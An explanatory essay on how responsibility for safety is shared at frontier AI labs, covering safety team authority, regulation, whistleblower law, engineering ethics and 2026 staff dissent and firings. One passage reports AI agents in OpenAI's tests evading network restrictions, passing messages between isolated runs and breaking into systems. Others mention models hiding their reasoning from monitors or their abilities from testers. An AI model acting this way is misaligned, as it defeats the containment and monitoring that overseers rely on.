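Anthropic gave the fullest answer. It said safety was embedded across all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", which is a fair objection to counting job titles. It also said that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, a claim it could have settled by publishing the actual number.

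Even an exact count would be a poor measure of influence. Olson mentions that about a dozen people formed the core of the DeepMind team whose protein-folding work led to a Nobel Prize, and that one person was the main author of the long document describing how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. A few people can matter a great deal if the company acts on their work, but having more of them doesn't guarantee that it will. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote on leaving in February 2026 that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". By contrast, the safety official at a licensed rocket launch is only one person but has a legal right to an answer.

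### Teams without power

A company can set up a safety team, announce it, and then ignore it. Organisational researchers use the term "decoupling" for this kind of gap between formal policy and daily work. Two interview studies of AI ethics staff describe it in detail, though neither is specifically about frontier safety teams.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Most worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and four others worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

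The ethics staff had mostly friendly colleagues but couldn't require them to do anything. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team when it got in the way of a launch. Companies also rewarded results they could measure, such as revenue and monthly users. An intern had the job of finding proof that leaving a product alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, but he never saw anyone produce such proof.

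Without formal power, the ethics staff relied on persuasion and personal contacts, which reorganisations kept disrupting. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee, Dave, left his company because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, with nothing to protect him if he did. OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since 2024, so this finding may apply to them, although the company says its most recent reorganisations were meant to bring safety closer to decisions.

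An ethics team could also make other people less careful. Some product teams treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to pass all the work to the specialists, even when only the product team understood the model. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because small teams couldn't audit every product. He was probably right about the auditing. He also said ethical problems rarely surfaced at his company, although academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

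The second study, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), had similar results. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals from eight technology companies between February and July 2023. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that mainly sell to businesses. One interviewee described a team that had engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to find other teams willing to work with it.

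Some of these professionals built lasting procedures, including required documentation, formal pre-release steps and reusable testing tools, but the products often didn't change as a result. Ethics staff had much more success when they presented a problem as a matter of legal compliance or product quality than when they raised concerns that fitted neither description. Ahlawat and colleagues call this narrow range of winnable arguments "minimum viable ethics".

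Both studies draw on volunteers describing their own frustrations, and product managers might remember some of the same events differently. Much of the volunteers' work concerned fairness and similar harms, which are hard to reduce to a single pass mark. Engineers sometimes asked the ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues what score they had to reach, and there was often no clear answer. Safety staff at a frontier lab have an advantage when the company's published policy sets a threshold, because they can point to a rule its leaders have already accepted. They lose that advantage when the policy doesn't cover a worrying result.

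The safety teams in both studies had very little authority, so neither study is evidence against giving such teams more. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted leaders to make early reviews compulsory, and one wanted ethics staff to have the power to require changes before a launch. Interviewees also reported better experiences when product teams consulted them at the design stage, which supports Chen's case for integration. A lab could have safety staff work with the builders from the start and also give someone outside that chain of command the power to hold the release.

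### Who can hold the launch

In the launch example, if the lab has a strong safety team, the engineer only has to tell the evaluation team that the new model scored oddly low on the hacking test, and can then go back to the servers. Specialists read through the test records to find the cause. If they can't explain the score, they hold the launch for the three days a proper rerun takes, without having to persuade the product manager.

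Schuett's three lines would involve more people. The research lead who owns the model's risks should have questioned the score before the engineer saw it. The evaluation team has already signed off, and the engineer is asking it to admit a mistake two days before a launch, so the risk team has good reason to look at the result too. If the managers in charge still want to go ahead, the chief risk officer can take the matter to the chief executive and the board. Internal audit would be too slow to help this week, but auditors could later examine how a result that made no sense got through, check whether the same thing had happened at earlier launches, and report their findings to the board.

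All of this still depends on the engineer sending the message. The evaluators may have checked only that the score was below the danger threshold, and they have less time to look closely when releases come faster. An engineer who assumes the safety team must have noticed will say nothing, and the team will not use its power to stop the launch.

At a lab where the safety team is mostly for show, the engineer reports the score, and the evaluators agree that it looks wrong and write a memo recommending a rerun. The product manager thanks them, promises to look into it after the launch, and ships the model on schedule.

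## The view that responsibility lies with the company and the state

People who place responsibility with the company and the state think many bad decisions in large organisations are made without anyone clearly behaving badly. At the lab where the model ships on schedule, even the product manager was working to a date set by someone more senior. Asking each employee to care more would have made little difference, since they already cared. The lab had no duty to explain the score before release, and nobody outside it could penalise it for failing to.

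Supporters of this view argue that a single employee rarely has the information to recognise a serious danger or the power to prevent it. The company has far more of both, because it can see every test result, decides how much time and computing power testing gets, and sets the launch date. It also earns most of the money from a release, so it seems fair for it to answer for any resulting harm.

They add that a company left to itself will take too little care, even if decent people run it. Once a firm has lost everything it owns, further damage costs it nothing, so a disaster that kills thousands is no worse for its finances than an ordinary bankruptcy. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this, the race for market share and overconfident founders among the reasons market pressure may not make AI companies careful enough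 about catastrophes. Trout works for an AI insurance company and favours a narrow insurance mandate, and so has a stake in the conclusion, but the point about bankruptcy is standard economics.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two easy answers. Blaming whoever is at the top is often unfair, he argued, because that person may not have known what was happening, and blaming the whole group treats the official who objected the same as the one who pushed the policy through.

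Thompson only partly supports this view, because he concluded that individuals stay responsible for what they helped to cause unless ignorance or compulsion excuses them. But in a 2014 article he put more weight on the people who design and oversee an organisation's procedures, and asked whose job it was to make the next failure less likely. For an AI lab, those people are mostly executives, directors and regulators.

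The Hugging Face incident at OpenAI was a failure of this general kind. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), citing a UN scientific panel's brief, reports that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The delay fits the many-hands explanation, in which each person sees one harmless-looking piece. It also fits the simpler explanation that the engineers needed better training, so it doesn't settle whether the remedy is a rule or a more alert workforce.

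### How responsible employees could make an irresponsible company

Some people who worry about AI argue that a lab could take a risk that all its employees oppose. Suppose a lab must either release a model that might destroy the world or hold it back and probably go bankrupt. The two disasters are equally bad for the company financially. The employees would much rather lose their jobs, but the company might still release the model.

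The lab may hire selectively, recruiting people who think the danger is small, dislike speaking up, or can't easily afford to lose the job. No manager has to intend this. An interviewer who looks for "culture fit" may turn away worried candidates without noticing, and the most worried people may never apply.

The lab may also withhold information from most of its staff. If only a small team knows how bad the test results are, everyone else can work on the model with a clear conscience. The results can stay within that team without the company silencing anyone if the team has little money and few friends elsewhere in the company, and its members tend to leave before they get to know other staff.

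Even employees who know the danger and want to stop may fail to coordinate. Imagine that 200 engineers could run a dangerous training job and the lab needs only 20 of them. If one refuses, 199 remain, and the only certain result is that the refuser's career suffers. The job stops only if at least 181 refuse. All 200 might gladly refuse together, but each has a reason to wait for the others, and the company can replace the first few before the rest decide. Replacing them takes time and probably leaves the company with less skilled people, so refusing is not always futile.

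This argument shows that a lab made up of decent people could still be reckless, but not how often that happens or which mechanism matters most. It is also hard to refute, because someone who finds no sign of biased hiring can always suspect a subtler bias.

The same behaviour has simpler explanations. Many employees may treat the work as a job and have no strong opinion about where it leads. Others may sincerely support taking the risk because they expect a rival to handle the technology worse. If most staff fall into these two groups, few will dissent, so protecting dissenters will change little and the case for outside rules becomes stronger.

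### Responsibility in the companies' own documents

If responsibility belongs to the company, one would expect it to say what it will answer for. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) looked for such statements in 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", collected the top 25 results from each, and removed marketing and other irrelevant pages. They then analysed the documents' content and language, including what the companies left out.

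The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility. They accepted some themselves, mostly in the form of tests, safeguards and internal committees, and assigned some to governments, outside researchers and users. Google's policy on prohibited uses, for example, makes users partly responsible. The companies assigned many tasks, but De and colleagues found them much vaguer about who is answerable for harm that has actually happened.

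The companies did support some enforceable rules, such as requirements to publish their risk policies and test results, but they wanted those rules to be light. Anthropic asked for regulation as "surgical" as possible. Google urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law, warning that a poor rule could make the wrong people liable or even reduce safety.

This interpretive study approached public writing as a means of holding on to power. Its document collection ended in July 2025, before California passed its law. Companies also unsurprisingly don't accept blame on their websites, since their lawyers would object, and a court could hold a company liable regardless of what its website says. But the finding gives outsiders a reason not to rely on companies to define their own accountability.

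### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for whether anyone really controls a frontier lab. Someone must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop the system while stopping still helps, and must have something to lose by failing to act. They want labs to say publicly who inside can reject a decision and who is accountable for approving it. They also want labs to say who outside checks the decision, what those people can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

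They expect an answer to include a named person, the date the arrangement began, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop mechanism that somebody has used or tested. They also expect a lab that has never stopped anything to say so. They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops could mean either vigilant supervision or sloppy earlier work.

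Their first measure is to record in writing, before each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. The second is to place a supervisor inside each lab who has an employee's access and can halt certain actions. A fund shared by all the labs would pay the supervisor, and no chief executive could dismiss them. The third is to publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and to set a rule about which checks must finish before the next step.

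Any of these could fail if a lab adopted only part of it. Staff might log an objection only after the decision, so that the record shows dissent that could not have affected it. A contract might give the supervisor power to stop a launch but define the conditions for using it so narrowly that they are never met. A supervisor can also fail to use the powers it has. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had broad authority over it, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

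The evidence for the proposal is mostly analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed fifty older mechanisms, including bank supervision, referees and the cord any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line, and found that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. That is a reason to start small, but they acknowledge that theory doesn't establish that their measures would work. Their proposal also makes responsibility more personal than the view in this section suggests. The company bears the duty, but a particular person who was senior enough to decide otherwise has to sign for the decision.

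### What the law requires

European and American law already puts some duties on companies, and a few of them extend to staff. The most detailed is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code is optional, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but the AI Act rules it covers are binding, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them in August 2026.

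The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it promise to define who is responsible for serious risks at every level of the organisation. Its suggested arrangement closely resembles Schuett's three lines of defence, with a board committee overseeing all three.

The executive who leads the second line, which monitors the builders, must not also run research or product development. OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 put its head of safety under an executive responsible for both research and safety. That executive therefore could not lead the second line. OpenAI could appoint someone else or satisfy the Code in another way, but it would need to explain how.

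Companies must also give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible, and promote a "healthy risk culture". In the Code's examples of good signs, staff can challenge decisions, they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company acts on their reports. The company also reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about a serious risk that they reasonably believe to be true. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting still thought European whistleblower protection had gaps, and they recommended that the EU's AI Office open its own reporting channel.

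California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is narrower but binding. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must follow their own published safety frameworks, which were previously voluntary, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. A breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company of this size, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter one.

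SB 53 also bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and can make it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee even without the report.

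Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They have to send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports and responses with their officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. This makes it difficult for a middle manager to hide a complaint from senior leadership.

An early version of New York's bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, had a section on employee rights. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* describes a ban on retaliation with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits this section. It requires a safety framework much like California's and gives companies 72 hours to report a critical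 safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The omission matters less than it first appears. New York's general whistleblower law already protects contractors as well as employees, and covers reports of serious danger even when nobody has broken a law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. California's general law does not protect contractors or cover reports of danger when nobody has broken a law.

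Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit doesn't depend on an employee coming forward, although auditors still learn a good deal from what employees tell them.

### Who counts as a covered employee

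SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of model weights that leads to harm, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A person's legal protection can therefore depend on whether safety is part of their job.

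LawAI says the law could be read narrowly, to cover only the safety team or only its members who work on catastrophic risks, or broadly, to cover anyone whose work helps prevent such an incident. The broad reading would include security staff, because theft of the weights is on the list. LawAI thinks a court may have to choose between the readings, but that the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to safety in some way. The table applies this reasoning to some typical jobs.

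| Job | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who tests for help with biological weapons | Covered | Covered |
| Security engineer who protects model weights | Probably not | Covered |
| Researcher whose team must respond to security alarms | Probably not | Probably covered |
| Engineer who runs the servers | No | Arguable, if the job includes controlling access to weights |
| Designer of the chat window | No | Probably not |
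| Contractor who attacks the model to find flaws | No | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee |

How a lab describes jobs could therefore have legal consequences. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alarms gives its research teams a good argument that they are responsible for addressing the risk. If Musk's remark that safety is everyone's job describes how xAI assigns work, every engineer there could try the same argument. A lab that keeps safety work inside one small team has fewer employees who can claim the special protection, whether or not the lab intended this.

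California's general whistleblower law protects employees outside the definition if they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, which now includes a breach of SB 53. This covers a designer who reports that the company has ignored its own safety framework, but there is no clear protection for reporting a serious danger that doesn't involve breaking a rule.

Protection for covered employees is also limited. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI worries that these conditions will deter people who are unsure how large a danger is, as almost everyone will be.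 The act doesn't expressly protect going to the press. It also doesn't forbid a company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report, which may be easy if only a few people can use the channel.

### Rules and willing people

One objection is that people still have to carry out the rules, and a law that requires a test can't make the tester curious about a strange result. Regulators also rely on insiders. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't oblige a company to tell the state about a specific and substantial danger, and leaves that disclosure to a loosely defined group of employees. This is almost the reverse of what the view recommends, because although the law puts some duties on the company, it relies on individuals being brave enough to give the most serious warnings.

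Defenders can reply that rules reduce how much the system relies on engineers' willingness to act. Without rules, a worried engineer must persuade colleagues, risk a career and hope that a vice-president listens. Rules may require only that the engineer decline to sign a false statement or answer an auditor's question truthfully, which many more people will do. A rule that binds every lab also weakens the excuse that a rival would ship the model anyway, which personal courage cannot do.

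This is a good reply for problems that the rule's writers foresaw. It is weaker for dangers that nobody has described yet, and it assumes that the state can act on what it learns. LawAI doubts that it always can. The California office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a danger breaks no law. In such cases, outside enforcement adds little to the judgment of the company's own staff.

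### The launch, with rules in place

At a lab that follows the European Code, the odd hacking score should be noticed even if the engineer doesn't raise it. The company must write a report comparing the model's test scores across versions, so whoever compiles it must put the new score beside the older model's higher one. The report must also include at least five of the model's answers, chosen at random, from each relevant test. If the model refused half the questions, there is only about a 3% chance that five answers would include no refusal.

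The report might not delay the launch, though. The AI Office receives it by the day of release, or in some circumstances up to 15 business days later, with a shorter version in the meantime. People may already be using the model when an official spots the anomaly.

The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would be inside the lab before the launch, but may have no power to act on the one result that deserves attention unless the contract also covers results that nobody can explain. One of their triggers for a stop is the release of a model above a stated level of capability, and this model scored below it. The written record might do more good, because an executive who has to sign under the sentence "hacking score fell, cause unknown" may well decide that a three-day delay is acceptable.

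The engineer has weak legal protection. Someone who runs servers may not be a covered employee under SB 53. Even if the engineer is covered, the feared harm is a person using the model to hack a hospital, and LawAI reads the act as excluding cyberattacks that a human directs. The act might cover a model that hid its ability from the testers, but the engineer has only a number that looks wrong, and the law probably doesn't protect a message that reports nothing more.

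The case would be different if the lab had promised in its published framework to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and the engineer had good reason to think the testers had not done so. The engineer's message could then count as a report of a breach of SB 53, and California law would protect any employee who sent it to a manager or to someone with authority to investigate.

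## The view that each researcher and engineer has a personal duty

Weak legal protection makes it risky for the engineer to speak up, but it doesn't settle whether the engineer should. People who hold the fourth view think researchers and engineers owe the public a duty that doesn't come from their employer or the law, and that still applies when neither company policy nor the law covers the situation.

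The argument for a personal duty begins with what researchers and engineers know. When a stranger collapses in the street, most people expect more of a passing doctor than of anyone else, because the doctor can see what is wrong and knows what to do. Lab staff are in a similar position. Outsiders can't watch a model misbehave during training, and few could interpret the behavior if they saw it. If staff keep quiet about a danger, the public may not learn of it until the harm has happened.

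On this view, an employment contract doesn't cancel the duty, because people can only promise what they have a right to give. An engineer can promise an employer time, skill and discretion about trade secrets, but has no right to accept a risk of death on behalf of strangers.

This argument is strong for people who have seen something alarming, but weaker for technical staff in general. Someone who designs a chat window may know no more about the lab's tests for biological weapons risks than a newspaper reader. AI researchers also disagree about how dangerous their models are, whereas doctors mostly agree on what a heart attack looks like. So the duty has to depend on what a person knows and what they can do about it.

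### What the professional codes require

The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), an international society for computing professionals, states that "the public good is always the primary consideration". Members must report any sign of a risk that might lead to harm, and if leaders don't act, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". Under the code, following orders is no excuse, because people can cause harm while carrying out their assigned duties. The code also calls for "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning, and for frequent reassessment of any system whose future risks can't be reliably predicted.

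The American National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a stricter code. Its July 2019 revision requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must tell the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". If an employer insists on plans that break the applicable standards, the engineer must refuse to sign them, notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

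Both codes also protect employers. NSPE expects engineers to be "faithful agents or trustees" and to keep confidences unless the law or the code allows disclosure. ACM lets members disclose confidential evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself, but only to appropriate authorities. It also warns that careless reports can do harm. A worried AI researcher could read both codes and still not know whether they require or forbid emailing a journalist.

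The codes have little force at an AI lab, because nobody needs a licence to train a model and ACM can demand commitment only from its own members. A licensed engineer who refuses to approve a bridge can say that signing would put their licence at risk and that the next engineer will have the same problem, but an AI researcher who refuses a task has no such backing.

### The night before the Challenger launch

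On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that Challenger would probably launch the next morning at about 26°F (−3°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas. On the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, soot had got past some of the seals. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony about what the engineers did that night.

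On a conference call with NASA about launching Challenger, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Someone asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs from earlier flights, until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board.

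Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show its motors were ready to fly. That night the company ended up trying to prove they would fail, which it couldn't do.

Boisjoly and Thompson did what engineers should do under this view, in front of the people who controlled their careers. It is harder to say whether they did enough, though Boisjoly believed they had. He testified that he had had his say, that managers were entitled to hear an engineer and then decide, and that there was no point in his doing anything more. But when the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it, so Boisjoly might have stopped the launch by speaking up again. However, Lucas had a strong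 motive to say this after the accident, and several NASA managers had already listened to the engineers for two hours.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued with NASA staff during the private break. He told them he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's tested limits. After the accident, he told the commission about the conference call, according to the Online Ethics Center. Boisjoly also testified, and in *Post-Disaster Treatment* he describes the isolation and hostility he then faced at Thiokol.

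### How far the duty goes

People who accept the duty disagree about how much it requires. The mildest answer is that staff must object inside the company, as Boisjoly did. This requires the least sacrifice and gives better-informed colleagues a chance to correct a mistake. Most whistleblowers seem to start by objecting internally. Three quarters of recipients of US Securities and Exchange Commission awards for reporting financial wrongdoing had first tried to deal with the problem inside the company.

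Some think an engineer must also refuse to do work that seems dangerous. Refusal keeps the engineer from taking part, and it can delay a project that needs their skills or approval. It achieves much less when many colleagues could quickly do the same task.

Reporting to a regulator or the press can bring in someone with power over the company, but an employee can usually do it only once. Even if the company can't legally fire them, it can move them away from sensitive work. Employees therefore have a reason to wait for unmistakable evidence, which may arrive too late or never. Reports can also spread the danger they describe. If a lab finds a way to make models more powerful but harder to monitor, a public warning detailed enough to be convincing may help rivals copy the method.

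Resignation ends a person's part in the work, and a public resignation shows that their objections are sincere. But they also lose access to information and most of their influence over the company. The strictest position is that nobody should join a frontier lab, because most jobs there speed up the development of dangerous systems, and even safety research can make models easier to sell.

### Staying or leaving

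The usual argument for staying is that the lab will replace anyone who leaves. The new hire will do much the same work and may care less about safety, so the departure makes the company slightly more reckless without slowing it down.

The first problem with this argument is that replacement is rarely complete. Suppose a lab takes three months to fill a post and the new engineer gets 90% as much done. Over two years, the lab loses those three months plus a tenth of the remaining 21, or about a fifth of the total work. Labs pay very high salaries because they find good researchers hard to replace. Many people also think it is wrong to do harmful work even if somebody else would certainly do it instead.

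The argument also assumes that a careful person will stay careful. People who spend several years among colleagues who think the risk is acceptable, and whose shares vest only if they stay, may change their minds for reasons they wouldn't have endorsed at the start. But colleagues can also have good arguments, so a change of mind doesn't prove that someone gave in to social or financial pressure.

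The arguments for staying and for leaving both depend on how hard the person is to replace. Someone who is easy to replace does little damage by leaving but probably has little influence by staying. A researcher whom the company badly needs could achieve a lot either way. The case for staying is strongest for people whose own work reduces risk or who can point to decisions they have changed, and weakest for an engineer who spends every day making models more capable and plans to object later.

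Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He thinks this works because many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and because companies fear losing staff who come to see them as the villains. He also thinks events are moving too fast to wait for legislation.

### Warnings from OpenAI staff in 2024

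After resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, Leike also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied with a promise to keep raising the level of safety work and said it was fine if the company's safety bar delayed releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They didn't say how much computing power safety researchers would get.

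The same month, the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After an outcry, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but the threat alone gave former employees a strong reason to keep quiet.

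In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that they were among the few people able to hold the companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing so. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked that staff be free to go public if these routes failed. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. By then Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the dangers of AGI. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

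### Jacob Coxon and the staff groups of 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced it on X. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and is an example of someone outside the safety teams who decided that safety was his responsibility. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his judgment that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

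He complained that safety work at the two companies couldn't withstand the pressure around it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't accuse either company of faking that work. He also didn't report a particular violation that an investigator could check. His warning carried weight partly because of what it cost him. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

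Two senior colleagues publicly supported Coxon and kept their jobs, at least at first. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, said he was speaking for himself and that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems. Anthropic's tolerance of this is a point in its favour, but it also means that people can voice such views and continue to work at the company they are worried about.

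Staff had begun to organise before Coxon left. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort*, so the statement had support from some company leaders. OpenAI responded that the world might someday need to pace AI, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools.

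After Coxon's post, some staff asked for more. A New York Times report in The Irish Times, based on accounts from a dozen employees across the companies, describes private dinners, encrypted group chats and direct appeals to executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She suggested that people considering leaving should also ask how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

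The executives responded quickly. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down, but only if rival labs did too. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for model capabilities to improve more slowly, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea. But people at the companies worried that an agreement among competitors might break antitrust law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

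Staff pressure may have had clearer effects on the companies' politics. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that Brockman cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers say they also helped move OpenAI towards supporting regulation, including an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI says it bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology, and sources close to the companies say executives were also responding to public anger. It is plausible that researchers had influence, since top researchers are scarce and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but their effect is hard to separate from that of other events that autumn.

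That influence is also a reason for unease, because nobody elected these researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that they had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. Supporters can answer that the executives weren't elected either.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Over the summer the three had raised concerns about new designs that would let models reason for longer without writing down their steps, depriving monitors of one of their best sources of evidence. Balesni helped write a proposal that companies agree not to build such models. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt,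 then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets first. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Greenblatt had been hired by METR to help with.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report confused, though he said he too worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

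OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. It also says it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

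All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says managers told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. Wang says the stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier and had immediately reported opening one sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

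Wiblin thinks the reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the firings happened at the same time. That is some evidence against OpenAI, but a single leak inquiry can reveal different faults in different people, and a company may have good legal reasons to keep the details private. From what both sides have published, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI punished dissent, a real security breach, or both.

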